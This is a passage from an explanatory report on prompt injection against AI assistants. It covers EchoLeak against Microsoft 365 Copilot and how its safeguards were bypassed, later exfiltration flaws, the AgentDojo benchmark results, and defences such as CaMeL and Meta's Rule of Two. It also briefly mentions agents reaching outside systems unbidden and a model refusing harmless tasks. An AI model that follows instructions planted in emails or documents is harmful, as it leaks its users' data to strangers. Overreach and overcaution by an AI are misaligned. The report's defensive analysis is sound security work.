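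Microsoft had three protections. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the web page that displayed the answers could load content only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all three. The failures of the link filter and the address restriction were fairly conventional software mistakes. Fixing either would have stopped this version of the attack, but the model would have been just as likely to follow an outsider's instructions.

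Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made the first repairs in April and fully fixed the flaw in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the same dates for the report and the final patch. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers didn't have to install anything, but they could also do little to protect themselves before the fix. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

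Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in its entry on the GCVE record three days after publication. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement because Microsoft holds the logs, and a victim would have noticed very little, since the researchers could even keep Copilot from citing the email as a source. Still, EchoLeak is best described as a working demonstration, because there is no evidence of a real theft.

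Sources differ on how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from a production system. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could extract only very limited data. His claim is easier to defend, because Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists 14 earlier reports of such data theft in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others, starting in April 2023.

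### Who attacks and who gets hurt

In its Skeleton Key post, Microsoft assumed an attacker with legitimate access to the model, which the EchoLeak attacker didn't have. The table compares EchoLeak with the kind of jailbreak Microsoft described.

| | Jailbreak by a user | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The person using the assistant | An outsider who can't use it |
| Victim | The developer's rules, or people outside the system | The person using the assistant, and their employer |
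| Permissions used | The attacker's own | The victim's |
| Requested act | Something the model would normally refuse | Finding information and repeating it |
| What goes wrong | The model complies when it should refuse | The model takes instructions from the wrong person |
| Who sees the output | The attacker, who typed the request | The attacker, without the victim's knowledge |

If an employee asks Copilot to find the most sensitive item in her project files and repeat it to her, Copilot should do so, because she can already open the files and nobody else sees the answer. But if the same request arrives in a stranger's email and the answer goes to the stranger, it is data theft. The model, files and permissions are the same in both cases, and the model does mostly the same things.

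Refusal training is therefore a poor defence against this kind of attack, since a request to search and summarise is harmful only because of who made it and who gets the result. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the harmfulness direction might show nothing unusual, and the model would not be mistaken about the content of the request. (Nobody has published such measurements for Copilot.)

EchoLeak is consistent with the Skeleton Key post, which was about a user attacking their own session. Microsoft's earlier post, which defined "jailbreak" more broadly, had already covered this kind of theft. The choice of word affects what developers do. Willison says developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking often ignore it, because they don't think it is their problem if a model embarrasses the company that made it by giving out a napalm recipe.

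### From a 2023 warning to the lethal trifecta

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described this kind of attack more than two years before EchoLeak became public. It introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks on a model by someone other than its user. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user.

They reasoned from an older principle of computer security, that a computer should never run untrusted code. A language model can act on instructions in ordinary language, so for a model connected to a search engine or a mailbox, reading a stranger's text can amount to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. For example, Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and instructions on the page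 could control it even when the user couldn't see them.

Greshake and colleagues also listed what an attacker might gain, including fraud, false summaries, making the assistant unusable and stealing data. One scenario, very close to EchoLeak, is an attack on a personal assistant that reads emails, has access to personal data and can send messages. Another is a worm, in which an infected assistant emails the instructions to other people's assistants. They also noticed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. Similarly, Ravia says that Copilot's skill at following complicated instructions was essential to the EchoLeak attack. Capability thus helps injected instructions succeed, as it does with a jailbreak, but here the product needs that capability for its ordinary work.

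Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison reduced the conditions for this kind of theft to three, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It is exposed to text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to communicate with the outside.

All three conditions mostly concern P, the earlier notation for what the surrounding system permits. Each does little harm without the others. A stranger has no way to instruct an assistant that reads private files but never any outside text, and there is little to steal from one that reads outside text but has no private data. Copilot met the first two conditions by design, since it searched internal files and mail from outside together. It met the third by accident. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send an email by itself, and Microsoft had tried to close the other routes by which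 data could leave.

This shows the main difficulty in applying Willison's rule, which is that a developer may wrongly believe an assistant can't communicate with the outside. Willison observes that nearly any feature that contacts a web address can carry data out, and that even a link the user clicks can do so. When researchers report such a flaw, companies usually block that particular route.

Ravia proposes calling what happened an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a narrower category would help people build specific defences, much as a precise name for one kind of memory error helped engineers find a protection against it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, replies that this is the old problem of prompt injection and needs no new term. Willison is probably right that the mechanism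 is old. The category may still be useful, though Ravia's company sells protection against it.

### The confused deputy

Ravia compares the attacker's email to a program with few rights that uses a more privileged program to reach what it can't reach itself. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

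Tymshare's customers used a shared compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would save extra output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the extra output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

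The compiler acted for both the customer and Tymshare, with some authority from each, but it could not indicate which authority it was using when it asked to open a file. Hardy points out that the code for saving the output was correct when written, and became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler an additional right for an unrelated purpose. Copilot's history may be similar. Searching a mailbox and answering questions about internal files are each reasonable features, and the danger came from combining them.

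Nobody could have jailbroken Hardy's compiler, because it had no disposition to refuse anything. It did what its user asked, and the loss came entirely from how the system assigned authority. This is good evidence that a confused deputy is a different kind of failure from a change in willingness, although the two can occur together. Both occurred when Dana jailbroke the assistant that had a service account, since it then used the company's authority to answer her request. Dana's case is closer to Hardy's than EchoLeak is, because Dana, like Hardy's customer, was the deputy's own user, whereas the deputy in EchoLeak used its user's authority for a stranger.

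The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took up the idea in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by having it state whose authority it is using. They largely solved SQL injection with a method that makes the database treat a user's text only as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He warns of a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases on websites.

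He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the prompt contains text from several parties, a strict version of the rule would leave the assistant only the permissions that all of them share:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

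Suppose an employee is allowed to read her mailbox, her calendar and a set of project files, and an outside sender is allowed to read none of them. Once the outsider's email is in the prompt, the assistant is limited to the permissions the two share. They share none, so it may not open anything on the employee's behalf. To stop EchoLeak, this rule would have had to apply before the search, because Copilot fetched the email and the internal documents together, and removing access afterwards would not have removed the documents from the prompt.

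Applying the rule this strictly would make the assistant much less useful, since employees often want to compare a client's email with their own files. Reddy and Gujral accept a similar loss of usefulness when they suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and use outside messages only when the user asks. They say this would have defeated EchoLeak by design. That seems right, but they were reasoning about a system they couldn't examine. They ran no experiments, even though the text accompanying their table of defences refers to "our tests".

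### Similar flaws in 2026

Researchers have kept finding flaws of this kind since EchoLeak. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes one in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. A user made a harmless request for a summary of recent mail. Instructions in one of the messages led the assistant to submit the content of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form that the attacker controlled. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

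SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes another attack on Copilot, which researchers at the security company Varonis developed. The victim had to click a link, so the attack was easier to avoid than EchoLeak. But the link contained instructions for Copilot to search the victim's own mailbox or files, and these seem to have reached the model as though the user had typed them. If so, even a model that ignored every instruction in emails and documents would have obeyed them. Microsoft has fixed this flaw as well.

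In December 2026, the EchoLeak team, now at the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. As with EchoLeak, the instructions arrived by email and Copilot used the victim's permissions. The attacks sent data out through images in an answer, documents that Copilot had generated, and its tool for running code, and each route worked without the others. Microsoft closed one route in September and the other two in November.

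At least two of the ReLeak routes depended on Copilot features besides question answering. Every feature that uses a network is another possible route for data to leave, so a company that blocks these routes one at a time may never block them all. The magazine also says these attacks got Copilot to retrieve information the employee could access. Ravia claimed less for EchoLeak, in which the attacker took what was already in the prompt. If the magazine's description is accurate, the attacker no longer had to wait for the employee to ask about the right subject.

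None of these three accounts reports a theft from a real customer. Cato says it knows of no customers affected by ReLeak, and the other two describe what an attacker could have taken. There is strong evidence that assistants can leak data in this way, but only weak evidence about how often criminals exploit this. Researchers look for such flaws and publish them, but a theft could go unreported because the thief would keep quiet and the victim may see only an ordinary answer.

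### Why the model's disposition still matters

Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap, so we can't treat the first as only about willingness and the second as only about permissions. The overlap is easier to see if willingness depends on where an instruction comes from. Let $W(a, s)$ be the probability that the model does action $a$ when the instruction comes from source $s$.

A jailbreak raises $W(a, \text{user})$ for an action that the developer wanted the model to refuse. EchoLeak didn't need to raise the willingness to search and summarise, which was already close to 1 for the user, as it should be. It relied on the model giving a stranger's instruction much the same weight:

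$$W(\text{summarise}, \text{stranger}) \approx W(\text{summarise}, \text{user})$$

The left-hand side should be zero. Developers can lower it by training a model to prioritize its user's instructions over any text in a document that looks like an instruction. They can also mark which parts of the prompt came from outside, and David C says Microsoft has found that this makes injection harder. Both methods change the model's disposition, so willingness partly explains EchoLeak too, specifically the model's willingness to follow instructions from a particular source.

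Injected text can also use jailbreak techniques. Greshake and colleagues discuss encoding the instructions to get them past filters, and they report that jailbreaks were harder on GPT-4 but still possible. They also foresaw assistants that ask their users for passwords on an attacker's behalf. A model might well refuse to do that, whoever asked, in which case the attacker would also need to overcome the refusal. If a developer has told a model never to obey instructions in emails, an email that gets it to obey fits the definition of a jailbreak used here, since the model does something it was told to refuse.

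Making a model less likely to follow malicious instructions is worthwhile, but it doesn't rule out leaks. Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. Suppose 10,000 employees each have one malicious email that their assistant retrieves, and the model follows such instructions 2% of the time. About 200 leaks would result. Training that halves the rate would still leave about 100, and the attacker could send another batch with different wording. If the assistant has no way to send data out, no data can leak to outsiders, however often the model follows malicious instructions.

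## Limiting what a hijacked agent may do with its tools

Blocking an assistant from sending anything out also stops it from answering an email or paying a bill. Many useful agents have to read strangers' text and have access to tools that could do damage. In tool hijacking, a prompt injection gets the agent to use those tools for the attacker. EchoLeak took only information that Copilot had already fetched, but a hijacked agent might also transfer money or delete files. Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or design the surrounding software so that the attack fails even if the model follows them.

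### Measuring tool hijacking

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill saved as a file. Each environment also has a set of attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers hid the attacker's instructions in text that a third party could have written, such as web pages and emails. Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 cases.

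Fixed code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
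- The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

When the injected text correctly named the user and the model, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. Among the ten models tested in 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to hijack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

One of the simplest defences, and one of the better ones, had the model choose the tools it needed for the user's task before reading any outside text. The software then withheld the others. An agent summarising emails needs no tool for sending them, so an injected instruction to send one fails. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's. For example, an agent paying a bill needs a tool for sending money, which it could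 also be tricked into using to pay an attacker. The defence also fails when the agent can't tell which tools it will need until it has read outside text.

### Newer models resist the old attacks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent assigns work to several specialised agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The last column of the table shows the results when every agent used CaMeL, a design that limits what a hijacked agent can do.

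| Model | Harmless tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The low rates in the third column probably have different causes. Flash Lite lacked C. It solved few of the harmless tasks, so it would have failed at many of the attacker's tasks even if it had tried them. GPT-5.5 was skilled enough to do what the attacker wanted, but its W for instructions from a stranger was very low. GPT-4.1 had both the skill and the willingness.

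These results differ from the 2024 pattern, since the most capable model was also the hardest to hijack. Fable 5 resisted hijacking but also often refused harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark's environment with attacks.

A model that scores zero on AgentDojo may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues make this point about GPT-5.5, noting that attackers in a large competition, who adapted to each model, had some success against every frontier model tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests models with newly generated attacks instead of reusing a fixed one. DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted the fixed attack more than 90% of the time without any defence, and adding a filter that detects injections cut that attack's success rate to zero. With the filter in place, generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The filter also reduced the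 share of harmless tasks solved from 89.5% to 54.4%.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that none of 20 attacks on AgentDojo's bank succeeded against Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash. But while under attack, Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks and Gemini completed 60%. The sample is very small, but it suggests that an attacker who can't redirect an agent may still be able to stop it from doing its work.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

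*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces CaMeL, which assumes that outside text may fool the model that reads it. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The reading model extracts information from outside text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

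Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model's program has five steps:

1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Get Bob's address from the notes, using the reading model.
3. Get the document's name from the notes, using the reading model.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
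5. Send the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling any AI system to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The reading model may well obey. It can't send anything, and it can't add a sixth step because the program is already written. But it can still return the wrong address, and the fifth step would then send the document to the attacker. Willison's original design had this flaw.

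CaMeL deals with it by attaching tags to every value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. When the interpreter computes a new value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the result should keep all of their sources $S$ but only the readers $R$ that they share:

$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that someone wrote in advance and that allows or denies the call. For this example, the policy could be that a document $d$ may go to an address $a$ only if that person is already allowed to read it:

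$$\text{send}(d, a) \text{ is allowed} \iff a \in R(d)$$

If Bob has access to the document, his real address passes the check and the attacker's fails. When an address fails, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. The check works even if nobody recognises that the line in the notes was malicious.

The rule about shared readers resembles David C's advice to reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. But CaMeL applies the idea to individual values, so the agent doesn't lose access to all of the user's files because a task includes one outside email.

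The same policy would also require the user to approve sending Bob a document for the first time. *aiAuthZ* reports that a strict list of permitted payees cut the share of harmless banking tasks solved from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. Willison worries that people who see approval requests all day will start agreeing to everything. He also doubts that ordinary users can write good policies, since he finds it hard himself.

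### What can still go wrong

An injection can still affect anything the policies don't cover. In the example, it could make the reading model pick the wrong document from those Bob may read. It could also falsify a summary or, if the program branches on outside text, determine which branch runs. It can't add a tool call that the planning model never wrote.

CaMeL's protection also ends where it stops tracking which data is untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom worked on CaMeL, gave separate copies of it to a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data elsewhere. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's content as untrusted, but then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging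 agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and wrote a program that followed it.

This fault accounts for every successful attack on CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' table. They fixed it by passing instructions and data between agents separately, and none of the attacks then succeeded. EchoLeak suggests a similar weak point in a single assistant. The data left when the employee's software displayed Copilot's answer, so an interpreter that checked only tool calls could have missed the leak.

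*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program labels a customer "rich", then changes the label to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL treats the label as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the label stays public, even though it reveals that the balance is not low. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and each failure can reveal a little about secret data.

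These gaps show that CaMeL has no complete mathematical proof behind it, but an attacker would probably find them hard to exploit because the planning model writes the program without reading outside text. Garby and colleagues built an alternative that has such a proof. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, perhaps because the proof covers only the property it states.

### What the protection costs

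CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to the June 2025 version of its paper. Other researchers have mostly found larger drops in tasks solved, often with weaker models. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o mini solved from 48.3% to 35.4% and used about seven times as many tokens. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded.

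In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. On average, the models solved 59.4% of harmless tasks without a defence and 24.9% with CaMeL. They often failed with CaMeL because they couldn't write a working program, and one model failed to produce one in 68% of its runs. But of 13,935 attacks, only 20 succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 2,322 without it. When a model writes a bad program, the user's task usually goes unfinished, but the attacker rarely gains anything.

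Each of these three studies proposes a competing defence and required fitting CaMeL into its own test set-up, so the results may understate CaMeL's performance. As in its designers' own tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks. The results differ mainly in how many tasks the agent could no longer complete.

Many tasks fail because the planning model has to write the program before it sees any data. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't add a step later if an email requires one. A request to follow the instructions in the landlord's latest email is especially awkward because the user wants the agent to take instructions from outside text.

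More capable models seem to cope better with planning ahead. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures exclude failures caused by blocked calls. Garby and colleagues found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

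CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports delays 10 to 100 times as long as for an undefended agent. The overhead may be larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that their plans had to be long enough to cover everything that might appear.

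CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so it may discover a problem near the end of a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it starts. In one of their examples, a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, the check rejects it and reports the missing step to the planning model, which can then add it. The check simplifies loops and may reject some safe programs.

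### Two meanings of "capability"

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". In computer security, a capability is traditionally a token of authority that allows the program holding it to perform a particular action on a particular object, such as writing to a file. This meaning is decades old and appears in the subtitle of Hardy's 1988 article on the confused deputy, "or why capabilities might have been invented". CaMeL uses the word somewhat differently, for the tags that its policies check. In this report, both meanings fall under permission rather than capability, because neither refers to a model's skill.

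An administrator can remove a capability in the security sense by changing a setting, but removing one in the AI sense may mean training a new model on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Companies also mix the meanings of "capability". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, describes giving agents "more capabilities", such as access to private data and tools. Microsoft similarly described what a model is capable of doing "given the user credentials". A security engineer could take Microsoft to mean that a jailbreak grants no new authority, while an AI researcher could take it to mean that a jailbreak teaches the model nothing. The two claims need separate evidence. The jailbreak tax, for example, is relevant only to the second.

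### What refusal can stop and what permissions can stop

CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted. Suppose an employee asks her assistant to email a threat to a colleague. The planning model writes a one-step program to send it. Because the recipient is a known address and the text comes from the user, a policy that checks recipients and data sources would allow the email. Only the model's refusal or a filter can stop it. Policies would have been even less useful against GTG-1002, whose operators ran the agent on their own machine and could have written the policies themselves.

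Refusal training helps little when a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward a contract, because the request looks ordinary, as it did in EchoLeak. In this case, a policy on who may receive the contract is the stronger defense, because it blocks the message even if the model is willing to send it.

A company whose agents serve the public and read outside text therefore needs permission checks as well as refusal training, and more refusal training can't make up for missing checks. A policy that checks who may read each payroll row would also protect a colleague's salary if Dana jailbroke the agent, as her own credentials did in the earlier example.

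This protection weakens if the model writes its own rules, because permission then depends on the model's judgement, which the check was supposed to avoid. Xu and colleagues tested a defence called Progent, in which the agent's model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. The code enforced the policies correctly, but they were often too loose, and 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The policies were also too strict in places and blocked legitimate actions. Within two model families, more attacks succeeded when the model was larger.

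Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, CapLite, which takes its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before it reads outside text, the model must commit to every action that changes something. Code then allows an action only if the user has stated or confirmed the recipient, amount or other target. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL. It solved only 28.1% of harmless tasks, hardly more than CaMeL.

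### The Rule of Two

Most companies won't build an interpreter that tracks every value. Meta's rule is a simpler test that a developer can apply to a design on paper. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
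- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but [C] is broader than his third condition because it also covers changing things. An agent that deletes a customer's files has [C] even if no data leaves the company.

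Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant can search the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person must confirm each booking. A research assistant can visit any website and fill in forms, but it runs in an isolated browser without the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's live systems, so its developers filter what it reads according to who wrote it.

The rule is much coarser than CaMeL. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, can access the user's private mail and sends replies has all three properties, so under the rule a person should check its work. CaMeL would let it send many replies unsupervised and block only those whose recipient or content broke a policy. But the rule is easier to apply because a developer only needs to know what the agent is connected to. Meta admits that the rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as agents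 that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

There is little public evidence of how far products adopted such limits in 2026. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August, tells companies that a valid credential doesn't settle which actions an agent is authorised to take, and that security teams should also check on whose behalf the agent is acting. This distinction is right, but the guide doesn't show what customers do in practice. The ReLeak attacks suggest that Microsoft 365 Copilot still combined all three of Meta's properties for much of the year, and that Microsoft was still closing individual attack routes in November.

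Agents can also take unauthorised actions without an attacker. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their own agents had reached outside systems, and the published reports did not give a jailbreak as the cause. A permission check can still help, because it applies to a tool call whatever led the agent to make it. The Rule of Two helps less, because it is meant to break an attacker's chain of steps. Meta's coding agent satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted text, yet it can change live systems and could do serious damage by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and tells developers to keep following the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.
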